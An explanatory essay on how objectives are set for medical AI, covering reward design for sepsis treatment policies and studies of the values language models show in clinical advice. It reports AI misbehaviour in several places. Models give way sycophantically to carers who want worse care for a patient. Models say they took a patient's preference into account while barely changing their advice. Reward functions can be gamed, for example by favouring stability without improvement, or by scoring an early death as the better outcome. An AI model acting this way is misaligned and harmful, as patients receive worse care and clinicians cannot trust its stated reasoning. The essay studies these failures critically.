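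Most sepsis researchers divide a patient's stay into steps, often of four hours. They sort the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. In a recent version by Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, the state has 48 variables, and the fluid levels run from nothing to more than 520 millilitres in four hours. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

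J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Tan and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward three days away keeps about 83 per cent of its value.

To find a good policy, the algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on:

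Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The next state is s′, and the maximum is over the 25 actions available there. The algorithm starts with rough guesses and goes through the records many times, moving each estimate closer to what followed. Points for survival at the end of a stay gradually come to count toward the estimates for the first night's doses. The finished policy chooses the action with the highest Q.

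A program that learns to choose treatments learns from the ones doctors gave to earlier patients, because it can't be allowed to experiment on patients the way a game-playing program can try a move and lose.

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It grouped patients' conditions into clusters and ranked every combination of doses for each cluster (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*). According to Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, the system earned 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. It would give Nadia's survival the same score whether she lost her fingers or went back to sewing.

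Even a reward based on survival has to specify when survival is measured. *MEDR* counts deaths up to discharge from intensive care, on the grounds that a system should be judged only on what it can control. For sepsis, *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) counts deaths within 90 days. A patient who dies three weeks after leaving intensive care is counted as a death only under the 90-day rule.

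### Points for getting better

A reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. A strong patient may survive poor decisions and a very ill one may die despite good ones, and the algorithm has to work out which of many doses mattered. Researchers therefore often add points along the way. For sepsis they usually rely on lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that rises as organs fail. The formula in *medDreamer* is

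r = a × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + b × (SOFA′ − SOFA) + c × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the prime marks the value at the next step. The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so one extreme laboratory reading can't dominate the reward. Clinicians choose the weights a, b and c, which must be negative for a patient's worsening to lower the reward. At the last step, a fixed reward for survival or penalty for death replaces the formula.

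Suppose a is −0.5, b is −1 and c is −2. If Nadia's SOFA score falls from 9 to 7 and her lactate from 4 to 3, the reward is 2 points for the drop in SOFA score and about 1.5 for the drop in lactate.

The formula can also reward a crisis followed by a gradual recovery. Suppose Nadia's lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2 points, because tanh cannot go above 1, while the four falls add about 6.1. The net reward is roughly 4 points, even though her lactate is back where it started.

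The SOFA part has a different problem because SOFA measures circulation partly by vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Raising Nadia's dose can therefore worsen her score even while the drug is keeping her alive, and cutting it can make her look better than she is.

Tan and colleagues also test a reward based on NEWS2, an early-warning score that runs from 0 to 20. At each step before the last, the patient loses her score divided by 20. The last step is worth −1 if she dies and 0 if she survives. A patient who scores 10 for three days and survives loses 8.5 points, while one who dies after eight hours loses at most 2, so the early death counts as the better result. An algorithm may never find a way to exploit this, but a clinician who saw the calculation would be unlikely to approve the reward.

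Xu and colleagues describe a related failure in which a policy collects points for keeping patients stable without making them any better. Their own reward, in *MEDR*, is

r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

where Φ is an overall health score, C(a) is the intensity of the treatment and λ is the price of that intensity. Since only changes in Φ earn points, a patient who gets worse and then recovers to the same level gains almost nothing. The last term discourages aggressive treatment that brings little improvement. But intensity is only a rough guide to harm, and λ charges Nadia the same for a dose that costs her a finger as for one that does no damage.

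### How the weights choose the treatment

Suppose researchers have two policies to choose from. Under policy A, 20 per cent of patients die and the average patient spends 8 days on a ventilator. Under policy B, 21 per cent die but the average falls to 5 days. If a death costs 100 points and a ventilator day costs w, the average cost per patient is

policy A: 20 + 8w

policy B: 21 + 5w

B has the lower cost when 3w is greater than 1, or w is greater than one-third. The algorithm therefore chooses A when w is 0.3 and B when w is 0.4, although one more patient in every hundred dies under B than under A.

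A weight of one-third treats 300 ventilator days as equal to one death. Few people could say whether they think the right number is 250 or 350, but 250 leads to policy B and 350 leads to policy A.

The weight also doesn't show why ventilator days are counted. They are miserable for patients, who usually need sedation and can't speak. They are also expensive, and a hospital that is short of ventilators might save other people by freeing one sooner. Nadia and the hospital's finance director could both want a higher w, but the director's reason would be cost rather than her welfare.

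### Rewards that nobody writes by hand

**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers the goal that would explain what doctors do. If they regularly give less fluid to patients with weak hearts, the algorithm infers a reward that penalises fluid for those patients. This uses knowledge that doctors might struggle to put into a formula. The classical method assumes that doctors' choices are close to the best possible, but Tan and colleagues point out that differences in expertise and hospital rules often make this false.

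Assuming that doctors' choices reflect the right goals is a serious problem for patient welfare. If doctors send people home early because beds are short, the algorithm will infer that early discharge is a goal. If they give one group less pain relief, it will infer that this group's pain matters less. Doctors' choices also don't determine a single reward function, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any set of choices.

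Another approach is to show people two courses of treatment and ask which went better, so they don't have to score either one. Developers train language models on similar comparisons. In medicine, the main obstacle is the cost of having clinicians read and compare thousands of cases.

Researchers can also train systems on separate objectives without fixing the weights beforehand. Bansal and Sharma (2025) did this with survival and length of stay in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*. A clinician could weight the two objectives 70 to 30 for one patient and 50 to 50 for the next without retraining the system, which is an improvement on a weight hidden in the code.

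It still matters who chose the objectives. Bansal and Sharma count length of stay as a burden on hospital resources, but Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that using it as an objective can reward premature discharge. Nadia would want a setting for the use of her hands, and there isn't one. Where people disagree about a trade-off, Zhao recommends reporting the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one outcome without doing worse on another. Policies A and B could both be on it, and a patient or her family could then see how the three days on a ventilator trade off against other outcomes.

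### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues wanted comparisons without paying doctors to make them. They used discharge summaries, the accounts that doctors write when a patient's hospital stay ends, and matched them to 25,370 intensive care stays for sepsis at a Boston hospital. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and gave the patient's course a score:

- 1 for a sudden or early death that different care might have prevented
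- 2 for a death after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3 for survival with a very poor outcome, such as a new and lasting need for dialysis
- 4 for a partial recovery
- 5 for a good recovery

The model also rated how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

The next step was to pair patients with different scores and train a neural network to give the higher-scoring patient the larger total reward. The network assigns a reward to each four-hour state and action, and Rᵢ is the sum for patient i. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two totals into a probability that the first course was the better one:

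P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Equal totals give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap in score and less to pairs with uninformative summaries.

Tan and colleagues then used the same algorithm to train one policy on this reward and others on handwritten rewards. They measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the gap was larger. The figures below are for a gap one standard deviation larger, after adjusting for factors such as age and severity at the start.

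| Source of the reward | Days alive without organ support, first week | Hours until shock resolved | Odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | × 1.62 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 | × 1.65 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | × 1.65 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.5 | × 1.36 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.2 | × 0.99 |

The new policy did about as well on deaths as the policies trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. It did better than them on organ support by about 0.2 days, or five hours. This lead shrank to 0.07 days over the survival-only policy in a second set of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

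Even these modest differences may overstate the new policy's benefit. Vasopressors count as organ support, and by the study's definition shock continues for as long as the patient is on one. A patient who received high doses therefore automatically does badly on both measures, and her treatment also differs greatly from any policy that recommends low doses, as this one tends to. The last row of the table supports that suspicion. Patients whose doses differed more from random ones had better results, presumably because those who needed almost no treatment were the furthest from a random choice. Adjusting for severity at the start doesn't fully solve this, because two patients who begin equally ill can be in very different condition a day later. Tan and colleagues say that their results are associations and do not establish cause.

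### Whose preferences the scores reflect

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries for comparison. They gave exactly the same score as the language model 72 per cent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (74 per cent). Because the clinicians and the model followed the same scoring guide, this is evidence that the model applied the guide correctly. The comparison did not test whether patients would accept the guide.

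The guide ranks outcomes by how successful an intensive care specialist would consider the treatment. It places a slow, expected death above a sudden one. That makes sense for judging doctors, since a sudden death is more likely to involve a mistake, but many people would prefer a sudden death for themselves.

The guide also tells the model that a move to hospice, or a plan not to escalate treatment, "strongly favors Score 3". Suppose Ruth, the patient with heart failure, survived sepsis and went home with hospice care because she wanted to die in her own house. She would probably get the same score as a patient who had hoped to recover but left the hospital permanently dependent on a ventilator. Tan and colleagues judge the policies on a separate scale, where discharge to hospice scores 0, the same as dying in hospital.

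A patient's own wishes can affect the reward only if the doctor wrote them down and the guide gives them weight. Doctors write discharge summaries mainly for the next doctor, so Nadia's summary might mention damage to two fingertips in half a sentence, and the model could reasonably give her a 4 or even a 5.

The Bradley-Terry formula requires only a ranking, which could instead come from survivors' reports of how they are doing six months later. The reward would then reflect outcomes such as the condition of Nadia's hands. These reports would leave out patients who died and underrepresent those too ill to reply, so developers would still need another way to rank those patients' outcomes.

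### Why old records cannot establish benefit

Researchers use **off-policy evaluation** to estimate a policy's results from old records before anyone tries it on patients. The simplest method is to look for patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. If the doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, only one patient in 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, would match it through 18 steps over three days. The 25,370 stays in the sepsis study would contain about 0.1 matches on average.

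Importance sampling uses more of the records by including partial matches. It suits policies that give each dose a probability. For each step, the analyst divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that the doctors would. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight. After 18 steps, a few patients can have such large weights that the estimate depends almost entirely on them.

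The main alternative, fitted Q evaluation, trains a model to predict the total reward under the new policy. Its estimates usually vary less, but its predictions are unreliable for doses that doctors rarely gave.

Bansal and Sharma used both methods to evaluate six algorithms. With all the weight on survival, one algorithm ranked fifth under importance sampling and first under fitted Q evaluation. The top-ranked algorithm under importance sampling scored 0.91, with a confidence interval 0.62 wide. These results don't show which algorithm a hospital should prefer.

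Headline results in this field need careful reading. *medDreamer* reports an estimated death rate from sepsis of 14.25 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent under doctors. The 95 per cent confidence interval given for that estimate is 14.6 to 17.5, so the estimate lies outside its own interval. In *MEDR*, Xu and colleagues report a score for sepsis 77 per cent better than the doctors'. That score is the total reward under a function that another language model generated, so it doesn't mean 77 per cent fewer deaths.

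The deepest problem is that records omit some of the reasons for treatment, and better statistics would not fix this. The same problem could make the nurses' phone calls look harmful. Nadia's doctor might raise her vasopressor dose because her knees are cold and mottled, a bad sign that nobody enters in the record. If many such patients die, an algorithm trained on their records may attribute the deaths to high doses. Every method of off-policy evaluation uses the same incomplete records, so Zhao treats agreement between methods as a useful check rather than as proof.

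One precaution is to keep recommendations close to what doctors already do, which makes a system less likely to recommend something almost nobody has tried. In Pei and colleagues' system, a language model trained on doctors' past choices proposes doses, and a second model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On records set aside for testing, the system's estimated value was 0.214 reward points above the doctors' (95 per cent confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). The method can't supply doctors' unrecorded reasons for their choices, and the gain is still an estimate from old records.

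Zhao arranges the evidence that a treatment policy needs as a ladder with six rungs:

1. a clinically sensible definition of the problem, including the reward
2. data that can support a fair comparison
3. estimates of the policy's value, with their uncertainty
4. stress tests, such as changes to the reward or the mix of patients
5. prospective studies in real clinics
6. monitoring after launch

Most published work still offers only the weaker kinds of evidence. Zhao doesn't dismiss it, because estimates from old records can rule out bad policies and suggest which ones are worth testing in a trial. But describing a high estimated score as a clinical improvement is a mistake.

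On the fourth rung, Zhao wants researchers to make sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis instead of a minor check. When small changes in the reward produce very different policies, Zhao writes, the study has "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". A paper that fixed w at 0.4 would present policy B as optimal, and its readers would have no reason to suspect that 0.3 gives a different answer. If the paper reported the best policy for every w from 0 to 1, readers would see that the best policy changes at one-third and could debate whether w should be above or below that value.

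Some constraints on treatment should not be given a weight in the reward function. Suppose a patient has refused blood on religious grounds, and the developers set a penalty of 30 points for a transfusion and 100 for a death. The system will then recommend blood, despite her refusal, whenever it estimates that a transfusion would cut her risk of death by more than 30 percentage points. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can override them if the other rewards are large enough. The same reasoning applies to a patient's refusal.

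A large penalty may not solve this, because routine processing may shrink it. Tan and colleagues cut off the most extreme 1 per cent of rewards at each end and rescale the rest to a range from −1 to 1, which would reduce a rare penalty of 1,000 points to 1 at most. It is safer to remove the forbidden action from the list before the system ranks anything. That would be impossible with their 25 actions, because the fluid levels combine blood products with salt solutions, so a recommended level would not specify which to give.

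## What language models prioritise when they give medical advice

A language model's priorities come from several sources at once, so researchers mostly have to infer them from its answers. The model can recommend almost anything, and nobody gives it a scored list of outcomes. A sepsis policy, by contrast, chooses from 25 combinations of doses, and its designers decide how many points each outcome is worth.

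### How goals enter the model

Ruth, the patient with heart failure, is at home again and asks a chatbot whether she can skip her water tablets at weekends. The chatbot might tell her firmly not to, ask why she wants to, or suggest that she talk to her doctor about taking them earlier in the day. All three replies could be medically sound, and which one she gets depends partly on what the developers rewarded.

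The raters whose rankings guide the training see each answer but not what happens to the patient afterwards. They might well favour a warm, reassuring answer to Ruth's question, and they would not find out if she later needed an ambulance.

Some developers also write down the values they want their models to follow. In **constitutional AI**, a second language model does some of the raters' work by comparing answers against a written document, the constitution. A reward model then learns from these comparisons. In its constitution, Anthropic tells its models to weigh people's autonomy, their wellbeing, protection from harm and fair treatment (Chandak, Alkin et al., *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 2026). These considerations are close to the four principles of medical ethics.

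Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) favour written values in *Alignment Plausibility* because a clinician or a patient can object to them. But they point out that every training step adds a proxy. The second model stands in for the constitution, and the reward model for the second model. A well-written constitution may therefore have only a weak effect on what Ruth reads.

A **rubric** is a more specific kind of instruction, a list of what a good answer to a particular question should and should not contain. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it uses physician-written rubrics to measure progress on qualities such as accuracy, safety and knowing when to send someone to a doctor. Even if a company never trained a model on its rubrics, they would influence the model's behaviour, because the company would tend to release the versions that scored well on them.

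The last source is the standing instructions from the company that deploys the model, like those that changed GPT-4's assessment of growth hormone in Yu and colleagues' test.

### What physicians' rubrics reward

OpenAI built the best-known collection of medical rubrics, HealthBench, with 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the collection covers 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks the answers for accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and adherence to instructions.

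Some of this would help Ruth. One of HealthBench's themes is seeking context, so a reply that asked why she wanted to skip the tablets could score better than one that only warned her. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best average scores doubled within a year, but that performance dropped by a third in the worst case. Models were still weak at handling emergencies and seeking context.

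In April 2026 OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, published by Becker's Physician Leadership, gives the first scores.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 on its own | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
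| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

About a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations, so scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions. OpenAI also built the test and ran its own models on it. On this test, the product built around GPT-5.4 made an 11-point difference, which is bigger than the gap between the plain version and either Claude or Gemini.

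The physicians had unlimited time and internet access and still scored 43.7. That doesn't show that patients would do better with the software, because the grading covers only the written answer. A doctor gets no credit for a point she left out, even if she would have raised it at the next appointment. The score also doesn't measure whether the patient took the advice, slept better or stayed out of hospital.

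### Scoring the harm an answer could do

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, judge medical advice by the harm it could cause. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians then rated each of 4,249 actions a doctor might take on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and 1 means that taking it could. Actions rated from 4 to 6 are borderline and carry no harm rating. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged it severe.

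The current version of the study compares 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases had a potentially severe error, and the clinical tools did best. Every system did better than giving no advice, which could have done severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, often of counselling or follow-up. Some of these may not be real failures, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. But Ruth's care also went wrong in counselling and follow-up.

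The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost. A model that recommended Wachter's $250,000 Alzheimer's drug would not be marked down for the price. Having to take a morning off work for a borderline test would not count as harm either. Wu and colleagues say that good decisions depend on patients' preferences, but their scale gives each action one rating per case. The ratings therefore couldn't reflect that Frank and Irene, who had the same risk of arteritis, would be right to make different decisions about steroids.

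These cases are questions from doctors. For questions from patients, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found that 5 to 13 per cent of chatbots' answers were unsafe.

### Fifty dilemmas and four principles

Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM to measure what a model does when two options are both medically reasonable and the choice depends on values. Neither of the two benchmarks above shows this. GPT-5.2 drafted cases from published ones, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Each of the remaining 50 offers two options and a reason the decision can't wait. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with a severe disability, and her parents want all treatment to continue. The options are to keep her on the ventilator or to remove her breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

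Chandak and colleagues gave the 50 cases to 25 US physicians, and in January 2026 they put each case ten times to each of 12 leading models. In 24 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers stopped requiring a choice, about 99 per cent of answers still recommended one of the two options.

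The written explanations sounded more balanced than the choices. On average they mentioned 86 per cent of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. A doctor who read one of these answers would see the opposing considerations but get no hint that half her colleagues might choose differently.

To infer priorities from the choices, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option as promoting a principle (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). For each principle, Δ is the first option's label minus the second's. If p is the share of times someone picks the first option, the model is

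ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

where the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. A regression finds the weights w that best fit the choices in all 50 cases.

Suppose the first option is to accept Ruth's refusal of her tablets, which promotes autonomy and violates beneficence. The second is to press her to take them, which does the reverse. Then Δ_A is 2 and Δ_B is −2. If a doctor gives autonomy a weight of 0.5 and beneficence a weight of 0.2, the total is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which means a 65 per cent chance of accepting the refusal.

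The last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of a principle = exp(w ÷ 0.262) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all four

The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. If Ruth's doctor has a weight of 0.1 for each of the other two principles, autonomy's share is 57 per cent.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
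|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Mistral Large | 22.1% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% |
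| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Chandak and colleagues compared how far each model's profile was from the pooled physicians' profile with how far individual physicians were from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range that covered 95 per cent of the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent.

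Being within the physicians' range offers only limited reassurance, because the distance measures how far a model is from the pooled profile but not in which direction. Some physicians were far from that profile because they gave autonomy much more weight, up to 81 per cent, whereas every model gave it less than the pooled figure. Six of the 12 models gave autonomy less weight than any individual physician did, and two of those six, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, were still within the physicians' range.

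### How far to trust the profiles

The shares depend on consistency as well as priorities. If Ruth's doctor had the same priorities but applied them more predictably, the doctor's weights might double. The doctor's chance of accepting the refusal would rise from 65 to 77 per cent, but autonomy's share would rise from 57 to 84 per cent. Models are very consistent and a pooled group of 25 people isn't, so comparing the two may exaggerate the difference. Comparing models with individual physicians is fairer, since each physician answered each case only once. In that comparison, six models fall below every physician.

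The labels are a bigger problem. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed only 59 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle, not whether it promoted or violated that principle. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The claim that GPT-5.2 differs a lot from these physicians is therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 puts avoiding harm first is not.

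The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, so they may not represent American doctors, let alone doctors elsewhere. The cases also don't allow much of what a good doctor would do when faced with a dilemma, such as asking another question, calling a colleague or proposing a compromise. Because the study has no panel of patients, it can show that a model respects patients' wishes less than these doctors do, but not whether the doctors respect them enough.

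### Mentioning a preference and acting on it

Chandak and colleagues also reversed key phrases in the cases so that, for instance, a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other. Three models then departed from their usual recommendation 23 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they were given the original case again. Patients' wishes had some effect, though the recommendation usually stayed the same.

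*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this more directly, using two cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added to each case either one of 12 statements, such as that the patient valued quality of life over length of life, or no preference. Four models each recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

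When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. Such a patient would therefore get noticeably different advice depending on which model the clinic used.

When the patient stated a preference, the models always reported taking it into account, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper describes this as 3 to 7 per cent of the largest possible shift, which seems to be an error. The largest possible shift is 4 points, so the range should be about 13 to 27 per cent. Where a preference clearly pointed towards more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the right direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5 per cent of the time.

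Basu then tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions on the chest discomfort case. With the original instructions, its advice moved in the right direction for four of the eight preferences tested (50 per cent). This rose to five (62.5 per cent) when Basu had it score each treatment against the patient's values, or state its own leanings before and after reading the preference. Having it list the patient's values first made it slightly less responsive, and adding a second pass by an "ethics auditor" changed nothing. None of the differences was statistically significant.

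This is a small pilot, and the models rated their own advice. A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone with chest pain may need the same tests whether or not she likes hospitals. A model that already recommends gentle treatment also can't shift much when a patient asks for it. The study's most useful result is probably the contrast between the ratings and the explanations, which means a doctor can't tell from a sentence about the patient's values whether those values changed the advice.

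### When the user is not the patient

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them even when that makes its advice worse. In medicine, the user may be a relative of the patient. For example, a man might ask a chatbot about giving his mother sleeping pills so that she stops getting up at night. She has already fallen once, and the pills would make another fall more likely. He is tired and worried and keeps asking, so a sycophantic model might agree in order to please him.

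*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* covers 450 such cases, divided equally among older people, children and animals. A language model played the carer, with or without a preference for worse care, and continued the conversation for up to five messages. Another model judged when the advice first became inappropriate. The last two columns below include only cases in which the advising model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

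| Model | Appropriate first answer | Later inappropriate, no preference | Later inappropriate, carer wants worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The largest increase came after a single follow-up message. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 7.1 per cent on the first reply to 42.0 per cent on the second. In one conversation, it offered acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's ordinary spit-up while still explaining why the medicine was unnecessary. Emotional pressure or claims of authority had little effect unless the carer also wanted worse care. The most effective argument was that the better care was too hard to manage, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 65.2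 per cent.

These percentages are probably too high. Two medical trainees checked 60 of the conversations. On a matched subset, a preference for worse care increased failures by 20.0 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 16.7 in the other's, compared with 46.7 in the automatic judge's. The simulated carers also never gave up, and many real ones would. But both trainees found an increase, so the effect isn't just a product of the automatic judge.

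The models rarely checked what the patient wanted. When a carer pressed for worse care, the models asked about the patient's own preferences, or advised the carer to ask, in 12.6 per cent of the replies where they first went wrong and 17.5 per cent of the final replies that were still sound. In matched cases involving older patients, a preference for worse care raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when the patient expressed it and by 33.4 when an adult child did.

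Giving way to a patient can be defensible. If Ruth understands the danger and still wants the sleeping pills, a doctor might reluctantly agree out of respect for her autonomy, but that reason doesn't apply to her son's wish.

Repetition may explain why models give autonomy so little weight in VALUEPRISM yet give way so easily in the carer study. In VALUEPRISM, the patient's wish appears in the case description and the model answers once. Most models in the carer study also held firm on the first reply, then gave way later. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of choices. If this is right, a patient who states her wishes once and politely has less influence than a relative who argues for five messages.

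### A constitution for clinical advice

Williams and colleagues think general constitutions are too vague to prevent this. They propose that developers write a clinical constitution with the health professions and people who have lived with the conditions. Their main concern is mental health, where a pleasant answer can do harm. Someone with a fear of illness may ask every night whether a headache is a tumour, and each reassurance makes the next question more likely. A clinical constitution could tell the model to stop reassuring the person and help them tolerate the doubt. More generally, it would put long-term wellbeing above immediate comfort, autonomy above dependency and honesty above agreement.

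Under the proposal, clinicians would also help to rate answers during training, so that a model could be rewarded for disagreeing with the user when a good therapist would. After release, someone would monitor conversations over weeks, because a user's growing dependency doesn't show up in any single reply.

This seems a good remedy for failures that most clinicians would recognise. A rule that the model must ask what the patient wants before it accepts a relative's request would address a clear gap seen in the carer study. That study tried a simple version of this by adding an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first. In children's cases where the carer wanted worse care, failures fell from 40.1 to 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 80.8 to 77.2 per cent for Qwen 3 8B. Training might achieve more than an instruction,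 but Williams and colleagues did not test that.

A constitution would help less with dilemmas such as the premature baby's, because professional ethics doesn't settle them. Williams and colleagues say the constitution should allow a range of defensible approaches instead of a single doctrine. But when the baby's parents ask what to do, a model that gives one recommendation has to pick from that range without guidance from the constitution.

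### Steering and panels

The model could choose according to the patient's own values, as McDougall wanted treatment software to do. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can steer models this way, and cite evidence that current methods work only to a limited degree. Basu's results suggest the same. If the patient has a doctor to talk to, it may be safer for now to ask a model for the likely results of each option and let the patient and doctor weigh them, as with the separate numbers in the threshold formula.

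Another idea is to consult several models. Wu and colleagues found that combining models could reduce errors, especially when they came from different companies and so made different mistakes. The gains depended on having a strong model do the final review, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

Panels of models are probably better at catching omissions than at settling questions of value. Wu and colleagues' automatic grader only had to decide whether an answer included a listed action, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a study cited by *No-Harm-Jury*, models instead gave each answer an overall score, and agreement between them was 0.042, barely above chance, although each model was consistent with itself. In response, *No-Harm-Jury* uses a jury of models to score harm.

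A panel also can't add a priority that all its members lack. The average weight on autonomy across the 12 VALUEPRISM models is about 16 per cent, slightly below the lowest weight any physician gave it. Chandak and colleagues add that choosing the members and the voting rule is itself a value judgement. A majority vote would also hide the disagreement, which may be the most useful thing a panel produces. Ruth might learn more from hearing that two models out of five would let her stop the tablets, and why, than from the verdict of the other three.

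### One adviser for millions of patients

As a group, the 12 models were about as diverse as the 25 physicians. But Ruth, like millions of others, uses just one model, whichever is on her phone or in her clinic's software. Chandak and colleagues worry that one set of priorities could reach all of them, without the protection that patients now get from changing doctors or seeking a second opinion.

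Medical advice from doctors already varies in a way that is hardly fair and doesn't respect anyone's values. In half of the VALUEPRISM dilemmas, the advice a patient got would depend heavily on which doctor was on duty. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which doctors' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did.

To weigh the two arguments, suppose 100 patients face the same choice. If well informed, 60 would want option A and 40 would want option B.

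| Who advises them | Patients whose advice fits their values |
|---|---|
| Doctors who don't ask, 60% of whom favour A | 52 |
| A model that always recommends A | 60 |
| A model that always recommends B | 40 |
| Doctors who ask, and judge correctly 80% of the time | 80 |

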